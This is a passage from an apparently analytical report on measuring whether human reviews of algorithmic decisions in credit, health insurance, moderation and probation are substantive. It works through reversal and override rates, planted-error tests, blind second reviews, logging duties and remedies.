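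But *Gorman v. Wolpoff & Abramson* (2009) shows how the codes can limit a lender's duty. The court judged the lender's investigation by what the lender had learned about the dispute from the agency's notice. If the agency reduces Nadia's page to "claims paid" and leaves out the receipt, Larkfield can investigate much less and still have acted reasonably. Nadia would have a better claim against the agency, but she would first have to find out that it had left out the receipt.

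### How to read a reversal rate

Three hypothetical companies each refuse 10,000 people, receive 1,000 challenges and reverse 400 of the refusals. All three have a reversal rate of 40 per cent.

| Company | Wrong refusals | Wrong refusals contested | What the reviewers do | Wrong refusals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 500 | 400 | Correct all 400 | 100 |
| Careless | 5,000 | 800 | Correct half of them | 4,600 |
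| Short of documents | None, given what it knew | None | Approve 400 people who send a missing document | None, but others may have had the same document |

The careful company's rate is high because people with strong cases are more likely to complain. The careless company has the same rate even though its reviewers miss half the mistakes in the cases that reach them.

An audit of randomly chosen refusals can estimate how many were mistaken, including those nobody appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports an expert review of a sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019. The reviewers estimated that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, people appealed against 7.5 per cent of refusals, and insurers reversed a little over 80 per cent of those. That is about 130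 mistakes, 75 appeals and 60 reversals per 1,000 refusals.

If every reversal corrected one of the 130 mistakes, then at least 46 per cent of the wrongly refused patients appealed, compared with less than 2 per cent of everyone else. Wrongly refused patients are surely more likely to appeal, but a gap that wide is hard to believe, so some reversals probably came from new documents or from insurers that preferred not to fight. Even on that assumption, appeals left more than half of the mistakes uncorrected. The comparison is rough, because the audit covered 15 large insurers and the appeal figures cover the whole programme.

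New documents are a fair explanation only if they really are new. In some cases in that audit, the insurer had refused for lack of documentation, but the reviewers found the medical records already in the file were enough.

Low overturn rates are just as ambiguous. In 2022, Medicare's independent reviewer changed only 3 per cent of the decisions that insurers had upheld on appeal, down from 7.1 per cent in 2016, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*. In New York, independent reviewers overturned 46.7 per cent of 51,394 refusals between 2019 and 2025, as ACDIS reports in *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. Medicare's reviewer automatically gets every case that an insurer upholds, including hopeless ones, after insurers have reversed most of their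 other contested decisions. New Yorkers have to pursue the case themselves, often with several letters from their doctors. This difference could explain much of the gap, but the gap could also arise if Medicare's reviewer rarely examines cases closely.

Changes over time have the same problem. Healthcare Dive reports that New York's rate rose from 38 per cent in 2019 to almost 53 per cent in 2025. Insurers may have wrongly refused more people, or patients may have learned to send better evidence. A four-state study described in Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* also found a rate of 46 per cent, but about two-thirds of its cases came from New York, so it isn't much of an independent check.

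The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the three big credit agencies reported giving relief in nearly 25 per cent of the complaints it sent them in 2019, but in less than 2 per cent in 2021. The fall is suspicious because credit files can't have become that much more accurate in two years. The agencies blamed credit repair firms for sending complaints in bulk, which may explain part of the fall. But the bureau found that the agencies often gave no substantive answer when they merely suspected that such a firm was involved.

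Some extra data would help to separate these explanations:

| Rate | Possible explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Real review | Independent experts who re-decide a sample of contested cases mostly agree with the reviewers |
| High | Poor first decisions | A random sample of uncontested decisions also contains many mistakes |
| High | New documents | The recorded reason for the reversal is evidence missing from the original file |
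| High | Self-selection | Mistakes are much rarer in uncontested decisions than in contested ones |
| High | Nobody defended the decision | Many reversals are defaults or come without reasons |
| Low | Accurate first decisions | A random sample of all adverse decisions contains few mistakes |
| Low | Token review | Outside experts would reverse many of the decisions that reviewers upheld |

The random sample of uncontested decisions is the most useful item in the table, but companies have the least reason to collect it because it costs money and may reveal mistakes that nobody has complained about. CMS has proposed that insurers publish the numbers behind their percentages. That would be a good start, but counts of appeals can't replace an audit of uncontested decisions.

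### Is a right to contest worth having?

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a right to contest AI decisions. They think debates about regulating AI have focused on managing whole systems and neglected the individual who wants to fight a decision. They argue that letting people contest decisions can correct errors, respect people's dignity and hold powerful companies accountable. Private companies already run such procedures, for example for disputed credit card charges. Kaminski and Urban stress that the design matters. A law can set out each step or leave the procedure to the company, and it can give people firm grounds for winning or only the right to be heard.

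Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) against relying on individual rights to explanations. They called the belief that such rights will protect most people a "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them. Contesting a decision is even harder than getting an explanation, because people have to read the explanation and then argue with it. Edwards and Veale put more hope in tools that don't depend on individuals, such as impact assessments, certification and better design from the start.

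The insurance figures support parts of both arguments. In a single year, appeals won approval for at least some of the requested care in about 380,000 Medicare Advantage cases. Appeal records also allowed the inspector general to identify the problem with nursing facilities, so contesting decisions can expose faults in a whole system. But nobody appealed 82 per cent of the nursing facility refusals, even though those patients had just been in hospital and doctors could appeal for them.

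Professionals seem to contest decisions far more effectively than patients. *Variation in medical claim denials*, a 2026 paper, covers bills that doctors and hospitals sent to insurers. Medicare Advantage insurers at first refused 20.0 per cent of inpatient claims but later overturned 58.5 per cent of those refusals. That is a share of all refusals, contested or not, and the comparable figure for prior authorisation was 9 per cent. A hospital has a dedicated billing department, which can often fix a claim by correcting a code. The burden is uneven even among professionals, and the paper's title describes safety-net providers, which treat many poor patients, as "hardest hit".

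The credit evidence fits Edwards and Veale's argument less well. CFPB research from 2021 found that disputes were more common on the files of people in mostly Black and Hispanic areas, young people and people with low credit scores, so disadvantaged people do use this right. They may have more wrong or damaging entries to dispute, in which case they also do more of the unpaid work of correcting the agencies' files. The 46 people in the FTC's follow-up who intended to give up fit the argument better.

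On platforms, where contesting a decision takes almost no effort, users won almost 50 million reversals, so the remedy is hard to dismiss as illusory. Yet they did not contest the vast majority of decisions. Making it easier to complain helps people who already know that something is wrong and care enough to act.

Kaminski and Urban seem right about design. Medicare Advantage sets fixed deadlines, lets doctors appeal for their patients, and automatically sends any refusal the insurer upholds to an outside reviewer. American credit law requires a "reasonable" investigation, and agencies and lenders have spent decades in court over how little they can do to meet that standard. The comparison is imperfect because an insurer's incentives differ from a credit agency's, but the credit model is still a poor choice for contesting decisions about loans or jobs.

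Edwards and Veale's warning is a good reason not to rely on contest alone, but a weak reason to do without it. Their objection would be much weaker if a successful challenge also helped people who hadn't made one. If Larkfield sent 400 customers' bills to old addresses and then admitted its mistake to Nadia, it could check the other 399 accounts without waiting for those customers to write in. Medicare Advantage insurers could likewise re-examine a random sample of the nursing facility refusals that nobody appealed, to estimate how many were wrong. The share would be lower than 95 per cent if, as seems likely, the people who appealed had stronger cases.

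## Measuring whether reviews are substantive

An auditor who wants to know whether Nadia's bank gives people substantive reviews can start by estimating how many mistakes the whole process corrects:

errors corrected = wrong decisions × share who understand the notice × share of those who ask × share of those corrected

Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people in a year, 800 of them wrongly. Of those 800, 70 per cent understand the notice and 10 per cent of that group ask for a review. The reviewers correct 60 per cent of the mistakes that reach them:

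800 × 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 33.6

The bank corrects about 34 of its wrong refusals, or 4 per cent. If better reviewers corrected 90 per cent of the wrong refusals they saw, the total would rise to about 50. Even perfect reviewers couldn't correct more than 56, because only 56 wrongly refused people asked for a review. If twice as many people asked and the reviewers stayed the same, the total would rise to about 67. This bank should improve its notice before it spends money on training reviewers.

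The bank could instead review all 10,000 refusals. At the same 60 per cent catch rate, it would correct 480 mistakes. The reviews would take about 1,667 hours at ten minutes a case, roughly a year's work for one person. If the bank reviews only on request, and correctly refused people ask at the same rate as wrongly refused people, it gets 700 requests and spends about 117 hours on them. Each correction takes about three and a half hours either way, so the bank saves time only by leaving some 446 more mistakes in place. Reviewing on request corrects more mistakes per hour if wrongly refused people are more likely to ask than correctly refused people.

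These sums assume that every notice arrives, that only people who understand it ask for a review, and that every request reaches a reviewer. They also assume that reviewers never approve someone the bank was right to refuse. The 480 is probably too high, since reviewers working through 10,000 files would get tired and have no receipts from the applicants. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. An auditor should likewise label each of the four numbers as measured or assumed.

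The 800 is the hardest number to measure. As Sargeant and colleagues point out, nobody knows at the time of a credit decision whether the applicant would repay, and a bank never finds out about the people it refuses. The auditor needs a definition of a wrong refusal that someone can check, such as a refusal the bank would not have made if it had applied its own rules to the correct facts. Nadia's refusal is wrong by that definition. But the definition leaves out applicants who would have repaid, but whom the bank refused by applying its rules correctly to an accurate file. To learn about them, the bank would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse, and see whether they repay.

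### What to log

| Record | What to keep | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The version sent, and when it arrived | Whether some versions lead to more justified requests |
| Request | The date, the channel and any evidence attached | Whether requests or receipts got lost on the way |
| Software's output | The score, the data behind it, the model version and the threshold | Whether the score was right, by calculating it again |
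| Review | The reviewer's code, the documents opened, the start and finish times, the decision and the reason | Whether the reviewer considered the disputed fact |
| Result | When the bank changed the decision, and whether it told the credit agency | Whether an override had any effect |

The ICO, the UK regulator, tells organisations in its audit toolkit *Human review* to log each override with its reasons. Reviewers also need to give reasons when they agree with the algorithm, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of these agreements for rubber-stamping.

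The last row of the table is easy to neglect. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that only look like human control "fictional human oversight" and suggests checking afterwards whether reviewers could actually change outcomes. At the bank, the auditor would follow each override until the loan reached the customer's account. She should also check whether the same customer was refused again for the same reason.

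To check whether people understood the notice, the bank could phone 100 of them a week after the refusal and ask them to explain why it turned them down and how they could challenge the decision. It can't learn this from logs. Counting review requests doesn't measure understanding either, because people may stay silent for fear that complaining will count against them, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes.

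Detailed logs also make it possible to monitor individual reviewers. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warns in its draft guidance that monitoring can make staff less willing to question the algorithm openly. The bank can reduce this risk by giving managers results for whole teams and letting only the auditor see individual records.

### Two teams that override 5 per cent

An override rate is easy to calculate, and the Dutch draft accepts it as a starting point for further investigation, but it can't be more than that. Two teams could each review 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each override 50. Their override rates would be the same even if one team overrode the 50 wrong recommendations and the other overrode 50 correct ones.

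| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 5 of 950 | 47 of 950 |
| Wrong decisions after the review | 10 | 94 |

Team A cuts the number of mistakes from 50 to 10, while Team B nearly doubles the number, doing no better than if it had chosen its overrides at random. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. That comparison wouldn't distinguish the two teams, since both override rates and the machine's error rate are 5 per cent.

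Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two teams. It needs the hit rate H, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of right ones that they override. Sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong from right, is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Team A scores about 3.8 and Team B about 0.1, where 0 means pure guessing.

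The theory also includes a measure of how much evidence reviewers require before they override the tool. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that an AI tool's design can shift this threshold without changing reviewers' accuracy or how often they agree with the tool. At the bank, one design might lead to more wrongful refusals and another to more bad loans, even though the total number of mistakes is the same.

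The best threshold depends on how common mistakes are and what they cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in a simplified form is

required strength of evidence = (share of right decisions ÷ share of wrong ones) × (harm from changing a right decision ÷ harm from leaving a wrong one).

If 8 per cent of refusals are wrong, and leaving a wrong refusal in place does as much harm as overturning a correct one, the threshold is 0.92 ÷ 0.08 = 11.5. The reviewer should override if the evidence is at least 11.5 times as likely to turn up when a refusal is wrong as when it is right. If leaving a wrong refusal in place does three times as much harm as overturning a correct one, the threshold falls to about 3.8. Nadia's receipt should easily meet either threshold, but a vague feeling that she is honest probably shouldn't meet even the lower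 one.

No single override rate is correct for every organisation, and a quota can push reviewers to change sound decisions. If two of a reviewer's 100 cases contain mistakes and her manager expects five overrides, she must change at least three sound decisions to meet the target. She will probably choose cases where nobody is likely to object.

An override rate of zero is more suspicious. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* states that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. That's too strict for a reviewer who has seen few cases. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, she has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes in 50 cases (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). After 500 cases the chance is below 1 per cent, and her manager should ask why she has never overridden the machine.

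### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to put mistakes into the queue and see whether reviewers catch them. Both the Dutch draft and the British toolkit call this mystery shopping. The auditor could invent an applicant with a false debt on his file, let the software refuse him, and reply to the refusal with a receipt. This also tests whether the bank's mailroom or customer service team passes the receipt on to the reviewer.

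Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75 per cent. With so few cases, luck matters. A common way to calculate a 95 per cent interval, the Wilson method, uses the observed share p, the number of cases n, and z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 45 of 60 planted errors caught, the interval runs from about 63 to 84 per cent. If the auditor had planted only 20 errors and reviewers had caught 15, the share would be the same but the interval would run from 53 to 89 per cent.

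Under the ICO toolkit, organisations should document a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance. The bank should do this before it sees any results, because without a target set in advance, most managers would find a catch rate of 75 per cent acceptable. If the bank required at least 60 per cent, its reviewers would pass, because even the lower end of the interval is above 60. If it required 80 per cent, the test would be inconclusive and the auditor would need more cases.

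A reviewer who overrode every decision would score 100 per cent on a test made up only of errors, so the auditor should also include similar applications that the software was right to refuse. Suppose reviewers catch 75 per cent of the errors but wrongly approve six of the 60 correctly refused applications, or 10 per cent. At those rates, if they reviewed all 10,000 refusals, they would correct 600 of the 800 wrong ones but also reverse 920 of the 9,200 right ones, which the catch rate alone does not measure.

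Results for individual reviewers are much less reliable. Someone who catches all five of five planted errors has a hit rate of 1, which makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction that adds half a hit and one planted error to the counts, making the rate 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92 per cent. The correction makes it possible to calculate d′, but five cases are still too few to judge whether someone is good at her job.

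When reviewers miss an error, the auditor has to find out why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the relevant information was accessible to the person from whether she was able to notice it. If the invented applicant's receipt never appeared on the reviewer's screen, training her to pay more attention would not help.

### Harm, recognition and rare mistakes

The auditor must not plant errors in real people's files. If she added a false debt to a live application and the reviewer missed it, the bank would refuse someone a loan because of a debt it had invented. Airports test screeners more safely, using software that projects the image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. The bank can similarly use invented applicants, but it has to block their loans automatically, keep them out of credit agencies' files,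 and delete their records before anyone trains a new model on the data. Real customers will still wait slightly longer, because 120 test cases at ten minutes each add 20 hours of work to the queue.

Staff may learn to recognise the tests, because invented applicants tend to have tidy files and no history with the bank, and to arrive in the same week. Cases based on old, anonymised applications and spread over several months are harder to spot. The bank should tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when, and ask them afterwards which cases they suspected. If reviewers caught the errors in nearly all the tests they suspected but in few of the others, the overall result overstates how well they review real applications.

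Even when reviewers don't recognise tests, the results can overstate how well they catch mistakes, because the tests make mistakes more common than usual. In an experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. Participants missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If a bank plants an error in every tenth file for a week, its reviewers will probably be more alert that week than afterwards. Planting two or three errors a month would be better, though reaching 60 would then take about two years.

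The auditor should also test reviewers with the kinds of mistakes that customer complaints and random audits have already revealed. Reviewers might catch misplaced commas but miss false debts, so a test made up mostly of punctuation errors would be nearly useless.

### Blind second reviews

Planted errors show how reviewers handle mistakes that the auditor thought of. To find other mistakes, the auditor can give completed cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's decision and ideally doesn't see the algorithm's score either. A third person then settles any disagreements.

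The overlap between the two reviewers gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose the first finds 30 genuine mistakes and the second finds 24, of which 20 are the same. The first reviewer found 20 of the second's 24, which suggests that she catches about 83 per cent. The estimated total is then

30 × 24 ÷ 20 = 36.

Together they found 34 different mistakes, so about two remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

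The estimate depends on the assumption that the reviewers miss different things. If neither has Nadia's receipt, the calculation won't count her among the missing two. Shared training or a shared office rule can have the same effect. For at least some cases, the second reviewer should therefore get more information than the first had, for instance by phoning the applicant.

### Auditing people who never complained

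In the bank's example, 744 of the 800 wrongly refused people never asked for a review. The auditor can estimate that number by taking a random sample of the 9,300 uncontested refusals and having experts decide them again, as the US health department's inspector general did with 250 refusals by Medicare insurers.

If experts find 24 mistakes in a sample of 300, the rate is 8 per cent, with an interval of about 5.4 to 11.6 per cent. Applying that interval to all the uncontested refusals gives roughly 500 to 1,080 mistakes. At 40 minutes a case, the audit would take 200 hours, which is more than the bank spends on all its requested reviews.

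An audit that relies on the bank's own file would have missed Nadia's case. The expert has to check the kind of fact in dispute at its source or ask the applicant, and some applicants won't answer. The auditor should report those cases separately rather than count them as correct refusals. The bank should also correct the 24 mistakes and look for other customers with the same problem.

Random samples can also reveal unequal treatment, but small ones are unreliable. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of an employer that receives applications from ten men and ten women and invites four of the men and three of the women to interview. The women's invitation rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold. But inviting one more woman would remove the difference, so the employer would need to combine many such hiring rounds before drawing a conclusion.

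### Time per case

Review time is useful mainly for identifying reviews that weren't substantive. If the log shows that a reviewer confirmed a refusal in eight seconds and never opened the receipt, she didn't consider it. A 20-minute review is harder to interpret, because she may have read everything or taken a break.

An average review time can hide many very short reviews. Suppose 500 of the bank's 700 reviews take 14 minutes each and the other 200 take almost no time. The average is still ten minutes. The auditor should look at the shortest reviews first and check what kind of cases they were, since a reviewer may need only a minute when the customer has attached a court order cancelling the debt.

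The Dutch draft suggests having reviewers go through the process several times before launch, with artificial data if necessary, to learn how long a decision normally takes. The bank can then compare the length of real reviews with that figure. A compulsory minimum review time would be a mistake, because staff would leave files open until it had passed.

### Hiding the recommendation

To measure how much the software's recommendation sways reviewers, the bank can hide it in randomly chosen cases. Suppose reviewers refuse 92 per cent of applicants in 200 cases where they see the recommendation, and 70 per cent in 200 similar cases where they don't. The recommendation then raises refusals by an estimated 22 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 29.

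Hiding the software's recommendation from some reviewers shows how much it influences decisions, but not whether that influence is harmful. The recommendation may reflect unpaid loans that tired reviewers would otherwise overlook. Experts still have to decide a sample of cases from both groups to find out which decisions were better. If hiding the recommendation makes no difference, the reviewers may be thinking for themselves, or the cases may be so obvious that anyone would agree with the software.

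A version that takes less work has each reviewer record a provisional decision before seeing the software's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses the share of decisions with such a record, and the rate of disagreement, as indicators of effective oversight. The bank could also track how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the software's decision, and how often they were right to. Reviewers who always give up their own view when the software disagrees aren't adding much.

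### Few published results

No regulator appears to have published the share of planted errors caught by a team that reviews decisions about people. The British and Dutch regulators both recommend testing reviewers with planted errors, but persuading an organisation to publish a bad result is much harder.

Few studies have observed human reviewers doing their actual work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that studies of oversight rely mostly on artificial checking tasks or on theory, and *LAAF* (2026) reports that independent evaluations of oversight have mostly used simulated conditions. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, examined which outputs a system would send to reviewers but not what reviewers did with them, and it calls for tests of actual reviewer decisions. Airport security, by contrast, has been tested under working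 conditions. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

An accident at the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, where a fault caused staff to see some wrong scores, is still the closest thing to a published planted-error test of an algorithm's reviewers. A recently reported fault at the Dutch probation service could be studied the same way. The service advises prosecutors and judges, and one of its algorithms, OxRec, predicts whether someone will reoffend. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) reports that OxRec contained swapped formulas and had never predicted accurately. The inspectors calculated that the risk was wrong in about a quarter of recommendations.

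In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, the state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), confirmed that the probation service had used OxRec since 2018. The service's procedure was close to what researchers recommend. Probation officers formed a structured professional judgement and only then used OxRec as a "mirror", according to a letter from the justice ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2026). The officers may have disagreed with many of the wrong scores. If so, nobody used their disagreements to fix the tool for more than seven years. The service could still assess how well the officers handled the wrong scores by comparing their advice in those cases with their advice in the others.

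### What registers and logging duties reveal

Public registers show that a review is supposed to exist, but not whether it is substantive. In their entries in the British register of algorithmic tools, departments describe how humans review a tool's output, what training the reviewers get and how people can appeal, but they don't have to report how often reviewers override the tool or catch its errors. Surveys don't show whether reviews are substantive either. In the government survey that the ICO cites, 67 per cent of organisations using AI reported "significant" checking of its outputs, but this was their own assessment.

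The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens went further by asking the Dutch tax administration about each of its selection tools. Besides the gaps in human involvement, it found that staff had tested very few of the more than 100 tools for bias. For over 15 per cent, they couldn't name the year the tool came into use. Without that date, an auditor can't compare decisions made before and after a tool was introduced.

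Once the EU's postponed high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations using them will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies that logs must identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. For a hiring tool or a credit model, a log could satisfy the Act without showing how long a reviewer spent on a case or why they agreed with the system. The six-month minimum is also short for someone like CK, who spent years trying to get an explanation from a credit agency.

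The Digital Services Act has a similar gap. Platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but they don't have to publish the same for their human moderators.

A British House of Lords bill would require public authorities to generate logs automatically and ensure that final decision-makers can challenge a system's output. LOTI considered it unlikely to progress without government support. LOTI's report also describes an Austrian ruling in which record keeping, routine human scrutiny and discussing results with the person all counted against treating a decision as solely automated. Good records can therefore help an organisation in court. But the controls LOTI lists are features of a process, and an organisation could have all of them and still miss most mistakes.

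### What to do when a review fails

The remedy depends on which number in the chain is low. If people don't understand the notice or don't reply, the bank should rewrite it and test the new version, or start reviewing some refusals without waiting for a request. If reviewers miss planted errors because they lack documents or time, the bank should provide both. If they do well only when the recommendation is hidden, the bank should keep it hidden until they have recorded their own view.

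Sometimes it's better to fix the algorithm than to improve the review. Suppose the random audit shows that 300 of the 800 wrong refusals come from one phone company's faulty records. The bank can stop using those records and prevent 300 mistakes a year, which is almost nine times as many as its reviewers correct and more than they could correct if the bank improved only the review.

The British toolkit calls for a way to review past decisions again, for example those made by "one rogue human reviewer". If a whole team fails its test, the bank should reopen the refusals that the team confirmed, starting with those where the customer sent evidence.

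An organisation needs another way to make decisions while it repairs an algorithm. The toolkit suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as manual processing, and on how long it should last. The Dutch probation service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026 and continued to give advice based on its officers' professional judgement, with a colleague checking the work. The fallback needs the same tests as the algorithm, because years of working with wrong scores may have influenced the officers' judgement.

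If reviews before a decision still fail, the organisation should stop claiming human involvement. A British employer would then tell people like Tom that software rejected them and offer them the safeguards for automated decisions. An organisation in the EU would also need to show that a contract, a law or the person's consent allows the decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore told the Dutch tax administration to examine whether it needs specific legislation for any tool that lacks meaningful human involvement.

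Nadia's bank already admits that software refused her, so it must give her a human reviewer who can change the result. If its complaints team fails to do that, relabelling the team won't fix the problem, and the bank has to involve people in the original decision again.
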